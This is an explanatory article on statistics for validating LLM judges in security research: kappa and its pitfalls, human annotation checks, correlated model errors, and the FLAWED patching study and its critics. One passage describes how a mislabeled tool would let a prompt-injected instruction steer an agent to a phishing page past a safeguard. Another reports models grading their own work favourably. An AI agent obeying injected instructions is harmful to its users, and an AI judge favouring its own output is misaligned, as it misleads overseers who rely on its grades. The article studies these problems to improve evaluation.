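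Authors now often avoid choosing one statistic by reporting several. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) compares a model's decisions with human ones using kappa, PABAK and AC1. Reporting several statistics is better than reporting only the highest, provided authors don't then base their conclusions on the highest. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic before seeing the results, and reporting raw agreement and the share of each label alongside it.

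They also point out that shared rejections can be valuable. When aircraft engineers go through a checklist of possible defects, most boxes should stay empty, and agreement about the empty ones matters if both engineers really checked. The same is true of a judge that clears false alarms, but agreement on "real" is more informative for a judge meant to find rare flaws. If a paper prints the four counts, 2, 4, 4 and 90, readers interested in either kind of agreement can calculate every statistic in the table.

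### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from 100 findings is an estimate, and another 100 from the same queue would give a different one. The standard error describes the typical size of that variation. A simple approximation, which statlab documents, is

standard error = √(*A* × (1 − *A*) / *n*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is observed agreement, *C* is chance agreement and *n* is the number of findings. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

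For the first table, the standard error is 0.05 and the interval runs from 0.73 to 0.95. For the second table, the numerator is the same, but 1 − *C* is 0.113 instead of 0.5, so the standard error grows to 0.24. The interval then runs from −0.18 to 0.76, which includes zero.

*Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) shows that earlier formulas for the standard error, including Cohen's own, tended to overstate it, and derives a better one. For the second table, the new formula gives a standard error of 0.18 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.65, which is narrower but still includes zero.

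The second table gives some evidence that the raters agreed more than they would by chance, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no real agreement to a good deal. Fleiss and colleagues give a separate formula for testing whether raters agreed only by chance, and by that test the table's kappa is 2.9 standard errors above zero. However, both formulas are meant for large samples, and this table contains only two findings that both raters called real. An exact calculation shows that two people who each picked six of 100 findings at random would have at least two in common about 4% of the time.

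Rating more findings would narrow the interval, but a queue with few real flaws requires many more findings. By the better formula, a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.1 would require about 115 findings with the proportions in the first table and about 1,300 with those in the second. At 15 minutes per finding, each human rater would need about 29 hours for the first audit and 325 hours for the second.

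### The Landis and Koch labels

Papers often translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on evidence about how much agreement a task requires. They offered the divisions as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Other fields have used other cut-offs, such as 0.67, which Artstein and Poesio mention as the accepted threshold in computational linguistics.

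The prevalence effect makes the labels even harder to interpret. The two equally accurate judges in the base-rate table would have "substantial" agreement at a base rate of 50%, "moderate" at 24%, "fair" at 5% and "slight" at 1%. With the better standard error, the interval for the second table runs from "poor" to "substantial".

Vach and Gerke object particularly to applying these labels to AC1, which is nearly always higher than kappa when the raters have similar totals. On the Landis and Koch scale, the random picks above would count as "almost perfect" agreement.

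The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* notes that what counts as good agreement depends on what the labels are for. A judge that only decides which findings a person reads first can be useful with a modest kappa. If its rejections are final, even a kappa of 0.84 doesn't show how many real flaws it discards.

### Statistics for other kinds of labelling

Cohen's kappa covers two raters who both label every item, and it treats all disagreements as equally serious. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters by comparing them in pairs. If nine of ten runs of a judge call a finding real, 36 of the 45 pairs of runs agree, or 80%. The statistic averages this agreement over all findings and then corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from all raters' pooled labels. Because of this pooling, it generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name.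 The difference is small when the raters assign each label at similar rates.

Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels, so it suits an audit in which five reviewers each label a different, partly overlapping set of findings. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With two categories and no missing labels, it is almost the same as Scott's pi. For the second table it is again 0.29, so using alpha does not remove the prevalence effect. Users can also define how far apart two labels are, although Artstein and Poesio warn that different definitions give different values for the same data.

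Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, is for two raters when some disagreements are more serious than others. If the labels are "real", "uncertain" and "false alarm", a team might count a disagreement between "real" and "uncertain" as half as bad as one between "real" and "false alarm". Weighted kappa also suits severity ratings from low to critical. Fleiss and colleagues calculated kappa with and without weights for the same 200 invented cases. Giving partial credit for some disagreements raised it from 0.43 to 0.51, although the raters' labels were the same. A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the team chose the weights beforehand and reports them.

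### Agreement is not accuracy

All of these statistics compare raters with each other. Suppose 50 of 100 findings are real, and 20 of those are weak hashing flaws, a type that the best agent in Xiong and Zhang's test mostly dismissed. Two raters both believe weak hashing is harmless. They reject those 20 findings and label the other 80 correctly.

Both raters call the same 30 findings real and the same 70 not real. Observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is (1 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 1.0. PABAK and AC1 are also 1.0, even though both raters missed 40% of the real flaws.

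A third rater labels all 100 findings correctly. This rater disagrees with each of the other two on the 20 hashing flaws, so the kappa with each is 0.60. Anyone choosing raters by agreement would keep the two who mislabeled the hashing flaws and drop the third.

When two raters give opposite labels to a finding that is either real or not, one of them must be wrong, so eight disagreements mean at least eight wrong labels. But both raters could be wrong on all 92 findings where they agree. The earlier estimate that each rater was right about 96% of the time depends on assuming that both were better than guessing, because two raters who were each wrong 96% of the time would also agree on about 92% of findings.

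Agreement can still support a claim of accuracy if there is outside evidence that the raters are competent. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, a paper on measurement in epidemiology, concludes that kappa can indicate validity in some circumstances, but cautions that the two raters' errors may not be independent. That caution is important when both raters are language models, or when a person labels a finding after reading the model's explanation.

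## Checking a judge against human annotators

Two raters can agree and both be wrong, so a high kappa is evidence that a judge is accurate only if there is reason to trust the other rater. In security studies, the other rater is usually a person. Researchers ask people to label some of the findings that the model has labelled, and treat the human labels as the reference.

In a sound check, researchers draw a random sample, either overall or within each of several groups, and make sure it includes findings the judge rejected. At least two people label the sample without seeing the judge's answers. The researchers calculate how well these annotators agree before the annotators discuss their differences, and report the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

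Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and found that 15 (21%) used model-made labels without validating them. The share must be at least as high among only the papers that used such labels. Authors discussed the risk in 60% of these cases, compared with 15.7% across all nine pitfalls in the review. Evertz and colleagues call this pitfall "label inaccuracy", but they recorded missing validation, so some of the labels may have been correct. They recommend that authors review a statistically meaningful subset by hand and report how well the annotators agreed.

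### Sampling what the judge rejected

In the worked example, the judge accepted 140 of 1,000 findings and rejected the other 860, five of which were real flaws. A random sample of 100 from the whole queue would contain only about 14 accepted findings, too few for a useful estimate of precision. Sampling 50 accepted and 50 rejected findings instead would give an estimate of precision to within about 10 percentage points.

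The two groups then need different weights, because each checked rejection represents 17 findings and each checked acceptance represents about three. Without weights, the 100 sampled findings would give an estimated accuracy of about 66%, although the judge was right on 90% of the queue.

If the judge accepts few findings, people can check every accepted finding and only a sample of the rejected ones. Liu and Böhme (2026) did roughly this in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. They ran five tools on 50 functions with known vulnerabilities and got 912 findings. GPT-5.4 compared each finding with the public description of the vulnerability and its fix, and decided whether the finding explained the known flaw.

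Two doctoral students in security then labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In the other two cases, the judge had wrongly rejected the finding. Liu and Böhme also checked every finding that the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation, and found one that it should have rejected.

Their results therefore contain almost no false matches, but the number of missed matches is less certain. Two errors in 50 is 4%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 14%. Creed, the tool Liu and Böhme developed, seemed to miss 11 of the 50 vulnerabilities, but in two of these the judge had rejected a correct explanation. Without those errors, the main result, Creed's recall, would have been 82% instead of 78%.

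This check validates the judge only on the question the students answered, which was whether a finding matched a known flaw. Liu and Böhme also inspected the first finding Creed reported for each function. Of the 27 that did not match the known flaw, 14 described other real vulnerabilities, so an unmatched finding is not necessarily a false alarm.

The sample can also miss errors from an earlier step. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) is a plan for a study that has no results yet. A text search will look through pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) for identifiers such as CVE numbers, and a keyword method will look for security-related language such as "SQL injection". Gemini 2.0 Flash will then decide whether each match refers to a vulnerability.

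To check the model, two of the researchers will independently code 360 pull requests that contain identifiers and another 360 that contain keyword matches. Both samples will cover people, bots and AI coding agents. The researchers will calculate kappa before they resolve their disagreements, then measure the model's precision and recall against the agreed labels. They published these steps in advance, so readers can check whether they changed the method after seeing the results.

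Both samples will come from pull requests that the keyword search has already flagged, so neither the model nor the coders will see a vulnerability described in words that are not on the keyword list. The recall figure will therefore apply only to the model, not to the whole pipeline. The coders will read the complete pull request, while the model will judge a single match within it, so they could disagree without either being wrong.

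### How many findings to check

Rooijendijk and colleagues chose a sample of 360 because it gives a margin of error of five percentage points for a population of 5,465 pull requests, the number with identifiers in their earlier work. That margin applies to percentages of the whole sample. If each type of account made up a third of the sample, the margin for each type would be about nine points.

When errors are rare, it is easy to read too much into an audit that finds none. If the judge's error rate is *p*, the probability that *n* randomly chosen findings contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 5.8%, this probability is still 5% for 50 findings, so an audit of 50 findings with no errors rules out only error rates above about 6% at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, this limit is about 3/*n*.

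| Findings checked, no errors | Error rate could still be | Time per reviewer, at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.5 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 75 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 250 hours |

In the worked example, a random sample of 50 of the 860 rejections would contain none of the five missed flaws about 74% of the time. The team could then truthfully report that it had found no wrong rejections, but that result would also be compatible with as many as 48 missed flaws. Since the judge accepted 45 real flaws, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 48% to 100%.

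The team can make better use of its time by sampling more heavily where it expects mistakes, such as rejections that changed between runs or types of flaw that the judge handles badly. It must still sample some of the other rejections to catch errors it did not expect, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Blind and independent labels

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger check. In this benchmark, AI agents write checkers, which are rules that make a static analyser look for a particular kind of flaw. Claude Opus 5 then judges whether a checker's warnings are false alarms, whether the agent followed a sound process, and whether the checker captures the vulnerability correctly.

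Three people with backgrounds in graduate computer science and software development each labelled 200 items for each of these three questions. He et al. spread the sample across analysers and programming languages, without favouring passes, failures or borderline scores. The annotators could not see the judge's labels or reasons, whether the checker had passed, or which agent had written it.

Hiding the judge's labels matters because an unsure reviewer may go along with them. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 of 200 findings, and a reviewer who can see its labels accepts half of these mistakes. The judge's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, although its labels haven't changed. Human reviewers can influence each other in the same way. The second group of reviewers for Tencent's alerts knew the first group's verdicts, so agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than if they had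 judged the alerts independently.

The three annotators disagreed on 57 of the 600 items, and a majority vote settled each one. Their Fleiss' kappa before the vote was 0.87. A vote or discussion leaves everyone with the same label, so a kappa calculated afterward would show perfect agreement however difficult the items were.

The judge matched the annotators' majority label on 556 of the 600 items. Its Cohen's kappa of 0.85 is almost as high as the agreement among the annotators, but the comparison slightly favours the judge. A majority of three competent annotators makes fewer random mistakes than one annotator, so it is easier to agree with. A fairer comparison would measure the judge's agreement with each annotator separately.

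### Which way the errors go

He and colleagues also published the four counts behind each kappa, which makes it possible to separate the judge's errors by direction.

| Question | Bad items the judge accepted | Good items the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Is the warning real? | 7 of 51 (14%) | 5 of 149 (3%) |
| Was the process sound? | 6 of 50 (12%) | 7 of 150 (5%) |
| Does the checker capture the flaw? | 12 of 69 (17%) | 7 of 131 (5%) |

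The judge accepted bad items at about three times the rate at which it rejected good ones. The counts were close, with 25 wrong acceptances and 19 wrong rejections, because the sample contained far fewer bad items than good ones.

The first row is the most useful for a security team. According to the human majority, about three-quarters of the sampled warnings were real, as were 95% of those the judge accepted. In a queue where only 5% of warnings are real, the same error rates would give a precision of 27%. This figure is rough because the false-positive rate comes from only 51 false alarms. The rate's 95% interval runs from about 7% to 26%, which corresponds to precision from 43% down to 17%.

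### One kappa for several questions

The judge's kappa of 0.85 depends partly on how He and colleagues combined the three questions. They counted "false alarm" as the positive answer for warnings and "acceptable" as the positive answer for the other two questions. Positive answers were rare for warnings and common for the other two, so the combined labels looked fairly balanced. This lowered the agreement expected by chance and raised kappa.

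If "positive" means "acceptable" throughout, the same 556 matches give a kappa of 0.82. Agreement among the annotators falls too, from 0.87 to 0.84, so the judge still comes close to human agreement. The kappas for each question and analyser range from 0.76 to 0.86.

Pooling was more misleading in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their system, SEAgent, blocks suspicious sequences of actions by AI agents. Its rules depend on labels for each tool an agent can use, such as whether its sensitivity is low, moderate or high. OpenAI's o1 and human annotators separately labelled 80 tools on five attributes, and the overall kappa was 0.9456. Ji and colleagues concluded that they could adopt most of the model's labels directly, with human review and minor corrections.

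Kappa was 0.77 for sensitivity alone. The published labels cover five attributes for each of 79 tools, and pooling all 395 labels in one table reproduces the overall kappa. Pooling lowers the agreement expected by chance to 12%, compared with 67% for sensitivity alone, because it assumes that a rater choosing a sensitivity level might by chance have answered "external" or "read", which are options for other attributes. The average of the five separate kappas is 0.89.

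People rated 62 tools as highly sensitive, and the model agreed on all of them. It agreed on 11 of the other 17. In five of the six disagreements, the model chose a higher level than people did, which might block some harmless actions. The sixth was over WebBrowserNavigateTo, which opens web pages and could take a user to a phishing site. People rated its sensitivity as moderate, but the model rated it as low. With the low rating, none of the four rules that Ji and colleagues tested would stop an attacker's hidden instruction from opening such a page.

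Ji and colleagues could find this error because people had labelled every tool, and they used the human labels in their tests. If they had checked a random 20 of the 79 tools, they would have had about a three-in-four chance of missing it. A single wrong label can leave a gap in the protection, so an average over all labels is a poor basis for skipping human review. It would be safer to have people check every tool that the model rates as low, and there were only eight here.

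### A check covers one version of the judge

A check against human annotators can also go out of date. Evertz and colleagues used three GPT-4-series models to repeat a published experiment on detecting hate speech. The results below are for the same posts.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 87% | 82% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 96% | 41% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 88% | 62% |

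The later models seem to have applied a narrower definition of hate speech. Researchers who validated the first model and then switched to the second would have missed more than half of the hateful posts while believing they were finding four-fifths of them. Security findings may be more sensitive to such changes or less, but readers often can't tell whether a check still applies, because 53 of the 72 papers in the review did not identify their models precisely.

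Researchers can reuse the human labels when the model changes. If Gemini 2.0 Flash is no longer available, Rooijendijk and colleagues plan to use the closest successor and report the change. Running a new model on the 720 coded pull requests would take little effort compared with coding them again.

### When the experts disagree

Human labels are a good reference only if people can answer the question reliably. The two students in Liu and Böhme's study agreed on all 50 findings, but they had a description of the correct answer. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) asked two experts the harder question of whether a program was secure.

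The study tests whether static analysis warnings help models write safer code. One of its benchmarks, RiskyPy, has 73 Python programming tasks. GPT-5.1 judged whether each resulting program contained a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. Two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, independently labelled 50 randomly chosen programs using the same definition. The study's published totals imply this table, where A and B are the two engineers.

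| | B: secure | B: not secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A: not secure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The experts agreed on 33 programs, or 66%. They would agree on about 47% by chance, so kappa is 0.36. With the better of the two standard errors described earlier, the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.58, which is "slight" to "moderate" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

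The judge agreed with the first expert on 37 programs (kappa 0.463) and with the second on 36 (kappa 0.467). Lunghi and colleagues point out that it agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other. The difference is only four programs for the first expert and three for the second, and differences of this size often occur by chance. It arises because the judge sided with the first expert on nine of the 17 programs the experts disputed and with the second on eight, but contradicted both experts on only five others.

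They also observe that the judge's labels fall within the range of the experts' disagreement. With only two possible labels, this must be true for every program the experts disagree on, because any label matches one of them. Random labels would also have matched each expert on about half of these programs.

The other 33 programs, on which the two experts agreed, are better evidence of the judge's accuracy. The judge matched the experts' label on 28 of them, or 85% (95% interval about 69% to 93%), with a kappa of 0.70. These results suggest that the judge does better than chance, but these programs are probably easier to label than the rest, so its accuracy on all 50 may be lower.

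Disagreement between the experts also limits how well any judge can score. The 17 disputes mean that at least 17 of the experts' 100 labels are wrong, so their average accuracy is at most 83%. Even a judge that labeled every program correctly could average at most 83% agreement with the experts, by matching both on the 33 undisputed programs and one on each of the other 17. GPT-5.1 averaged 73%. Some of the 27% disagreement must come from the experts' errors, but we can't tell from the data how much.

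A result based on one expert would hide this disagreement. Expert A would report that 60% of the programs were secure, and expert B 34%. A comparison between two ways of writing code might still hold, because a strict reviewer would lower both results, but the percentage of secure programs depends heavily on whose standard the judge follows.

The researchers' next step should depend on why the experts disagree. In 15 of the 17 disputes, A called the program secure and B did not, which suggests that B applied a stricter standard. A third expert's labels would then mostly reflect which standard that expert preferred. If the two had instead made occasional slips, the disagreements would go in both directions, and a third expert could break the ties.

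Asking the two experts to explain the disputed cases would be more useful. They may disagree about whether a missing precaution counts as a vulnerability, or about how much control an attacker has over the program's input. The researchers could then revise the definition to settle the point, give it to both the experts and the model, and repeat the check on new programs. If the experts agreed more often the second time, the judge would have a clearer standard to meet. The paper should still report the original kappa, since it shows how ambiguous the first definition was.

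Written guidelines don't remove all disagreement between annotators. Evertz and colleagues first tested their guidelines on a small set of papers and assigned two researchers to each paper, yet the mean Fleiss' kappa across their nine pitfalls was 0.55. They resolved most differences through discussion and took 25 of the 648 decisions to a larger group.

If experts still disagree after clarifying the definition, the researchers can report the judge's results against each expert separately. They can also keep the disputed programs as a third category and check whether the judge labels them "uncertain" more often than the others.

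## When the maker and the checker share mistakes

Two experts need hours of paid time and may still disagree, so researchers often get their second opinion from another language model. Some have several models vote on each finding, and others ask a model to check its own work. Both methods help less when the models make mistakes on the same items.

Suppose three judges each label 80% of findings correctly and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time, because all three judges are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If the three judges always err on the same findings, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each judge alone.

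### Effective votes

Most real judges fall between these extremes. Suppose two judges each mislabel 20 of 100 findings. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about four. The error correlation, ρ, measures how far the actual overlap exceeds that. For two judges with the same error rate *p* who are both wrong on a share *b* of the findings,

ρ = (*b* − *p*²) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)).

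The correlation between the two judges' errors, ρ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If both judges are wrong on the same 14 findings, ρ is about 0.6.

A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Averaging *n* independent votes divides their variance by *n*, but if each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the result is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 therefore reduce variance only as much as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent votes would. Ten are equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

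The same effect limits how much a second judge helps in the worked example of 1,000 findings, 50 of them real. Suppose a team accepts a finding only if both judges accept it, and each judge accepts 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones.

| | Real findings accepted | False alarms accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two judges, unrelated errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
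| Two judges, ρ = 0.6 | 43 | 61 | 42% |
| Two judges, identical errors | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The second judge would remove nine-tenths of the false alarms that got past the first if the two judges' errors were unrelated, but it removes about a third when their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

### How closely models' errors match

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote matched the reference label 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94%.

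All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Using models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, which people also disagree about. But the nine models were still worth only two independent votes on a test that asks which of two answers is better, where the correct choice is clearer.

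More accurate models can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three independent judges who were each right 92% of the time.

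Wrong reference labels could explain part of this correlation, because a wrong label counts as an error for every judge that gives the right answer. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for a panel of ten weaker judges, and the correlation barely changed. However, those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. They could matter much more for models that are wrong on only 8%.

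Correlated votes can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations, one set of answers came out significantly better in 79% of their resampled tests. When they counted each pair once, that fell to 52%. Likewise, security researchers who have ten models label the same 100 findings have a sample of 100, not 1,000.

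None of these experiments used vulnerability findings, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for code review. Still, the measurements are a reason to check for independence before assuming it.

### Models that judge their own work

A model that reviews its own output may also favour it, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text. Models that were better at this showed a stronger bias. The bias grew when models repeatedly revised their own answers.

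Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may be the better one. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) addresses this by comparing the judge's verdicts with test results. Its bias coefficient is the share of programs the judge calls correct minus the share that pass their tests. If five of ten programs pass and the judge approves eight, the coefficient is 0.3. A higher coefficient for the judge's own programs than for other models' programs would suggest favouritism. A coefficient of zero doesn't mean the judge is accurate, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out.

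Favouritism and shared blind spots need different remedies. Hiding who wrote a patch, or having another model review it, may reduce favouritism. But a model that overlooked a second route to a vulnerability when it wrote the patch may overlook that route again as a reviewer, and a model from another company may miss it too.

### The FLAWED study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a large study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet in which two models graded their own and each other's patches. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to fix six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Google Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. All six became public between late March and mid-May, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The researchers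 also chose flaws with complex official fixes.

The researchers varied how freely the models could work and what the instructions said about the flaw, and some of that information was deliberately wrong. Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix, which left 6,080 patches.

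Both models graded each patch. The model that had written the patch graded it in a new conversation with a separate prompt. The researchers averaged the two grades because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work, and they flagged disagreements for people to review. Model grading made a study of this size practical, since even 15 minutes of human review per patch would have taken 1,520 hours.

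1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results:

| Grade | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

### What the graders missed

In a hostile blog post, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), Davi Ottenheimer criticizes the paper using limitations reported in the paper itself. He writes that the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

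The grading scale had five outcomes, so some of the mismatches behind that figure may have been about side effects and not about whether the patch fixed the flaw. If people mainly reviewed patches on which the two models disagreed, those patches were probably harder to grade than average. But a review that relies on disagreements will miss any error that both models make.

The graders missed such an error in many patches for the Linux vulnerability, known as Copy Fail. flyingpenguin reports that the official fix contained an off-by-one error (a count or boundary that is wrong by one), which the kernel developers corrected in their next change. The graders' answer key included the faulty fix but not the correction. Of the 783 patches for this vulnerability, 248 had the same error (129 from ChatGPT and 119 from Claude), and the graders caught 24 of them.

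These numbers can't separate a shared blind spot from the effect of a bad answer key. Two graders with unrelated weaknesses might still have approved the error, because the key they both used contained it. Adding a third model with the same key would therefore not have given much protection.

flyingpenguin gives the study's reported rate of new vulnerabilities as 4.5% of patches, or about 274 patches. Adding the 224 missed cases would raise the rate to roughly 8%, assuming the graders had not already marked those patches down for some other new flaw.

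The post describes a related problem with the Chrome vulnerability. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders counted many of these as clean fixes. Both errors make the patches look better than they were, so correcting them would lower the 26.0%. Nobody has reported how many good patches the graders wrongly rejected, so the net effect of the grading errors on that figure is unknown.

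### The Trail of Bits re-check and 1Password's reply

The security company Trail of Bits criticised the study for making the models look worse than they were. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises the company's review, which found that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the study used only default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also reported that, excluding cases where a model seemed to have used the official fix, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

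Trail of Bits itself said that 86% was far too generous as a measure of success, since a patch can block one exploit and leave the flaw open to another. Comparing 86% with 26.0% is also misleading, because the lower figure excludes patches that changed unrelated behaviour. The most comparable figure in 1Password's results is the 46.1% of patches that the graders thought had fixed the flaw without adding a new one. The gap between 86% and 46.1% could come from incomplete repairs, grading errors and differences in which patches each side counted.

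Both companies had a stake in the result. 1Password was launching a research unit. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software, described in its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), and the FLAWED paper criticises two of the programme's patches. In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026), a former Trail of Bits employee, notes that the paper's three authors had also worked there. Hussain faults the paper for ignoring earlier academic work, including the review of pitfalls by Evertz and colleagues. The podcaster Josh Bressers, however, called the paper a breath of fresh air in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026).

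1Password updated its post in October and now says it wanted to imitate the constraints developers might face, such as default settings, limited budgets and wrong information about the cause of a flaw. It accepts that these constraints may have limited what the models could do, and suggests testing whether stronger verification changes the results. It has also released all 6,480 patches and the software used to grade them. But the updated post keeps the original percentages and doesn't mention the 65.9% match with human review or the missed kernel error.

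### Findings that survive a weak grader

The count of 248 faulty kernel patches doesn't depend on the graders, because the researchers compared the rewritten code with the corrected official fix. Anyone with the released patches can repeat that comparison. The researchers also read the patches and found that the models often closed the route shown in the example exploit but missed a parallel route to the same flaw.

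The finding that wrong guidance does harm probably holds too. 1Password reports clean fixes in 31% of attempts with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. flyingpenguin quotes a "fix rate" of 65.0% and 15.2%, which seems to be a different measure. In both pairs, the success rate with wrong guidance was less than half the rate with correct guidance. Random grading errors would normally shrink such a gap rather than create one. The size of the gap is less certain, because the graders may have scored patches too highly when they resembled the official fix.

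The exact figure of 26.0% is much weaker evidence, even apart from the grading, because success varied widely between the six vulnerabilities and patches for the same vulnerability tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation among the roughly 1,000 patches for each vulnerability were only 0.2, the formula for effective votes implies that the 6,080 patches would provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. More attempts at the same six vulnerabilities would add little information about how well models repair others.

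Success rates on other collections are higher. Wheeler reports that the best agent in PatchBench, a test with safeguards against memorised fixes and incomplete repairs, solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and that every agent failed the same 67. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* found that the best set-ups produced correct patches for about 45 of 63 vulnerabilities, or 71%, compared with 33 for a 2025 baseline. We can reasonably conclude that models often fail on complex repairs, but 26% is not a general success rate for AI patches. The FLAWED study also has no human comparison group, so it does not show that people would do better.

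### Consensus used as the reference label

Some researchers treat the majority vote of a panel of models as the correct answer. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, did this to separate requests for working programs from requests for information. Five models from different companies labelled 3,133 prompts, and each prompt received the label that at least three models chose. Fleiss' kappa was 0.88, and the models were unanimous on 69.3% of the prompts.

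With five votes and only two possible labels, one label always gets at least three votes. Every prompt therefore met the three-vote threshold, including any that were ambiguous. A four-vote threshold or an "uncertain" label could have excluded ambiguous prompts.

The models may have agreed because the distinction was easy, but the unanimous errors in Kohli's experiment show why people should check some unanimous items, not just disputed ones. Kohli's task was more ambiguous, so its 9.1% error rate isn't a reliable estimate for these prompts.

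When researchers use panel labels to score other models, a judge that shares the panel's mistakes scores better than one that avoids them. The two raters who both dismissed weak hashing flaws shared mistakes in the same way. Kohli avoided a newer version of one benchmark because some of its reference labels came from models in the same families as the judges under test.

### When another judge helps

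A panel can still be better than one model. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping data with 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

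Models of different strengths may complement each other better than several of the strongest models do. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the error correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one averaged just 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3% on the same pairs, because the weaker judges also made more errors. On a second collection, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

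The number of effective votes is therefore a poor way to choose a panel without also looking at accuracy. It can even rise as the results get worse. When Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels to simulate judges failing together, the average correlation fell while the majority became less reliable. A team needs findings with trusted labels to see whether a panel beats its best member. Kohli's estimates of correlation settled after about 200 items.

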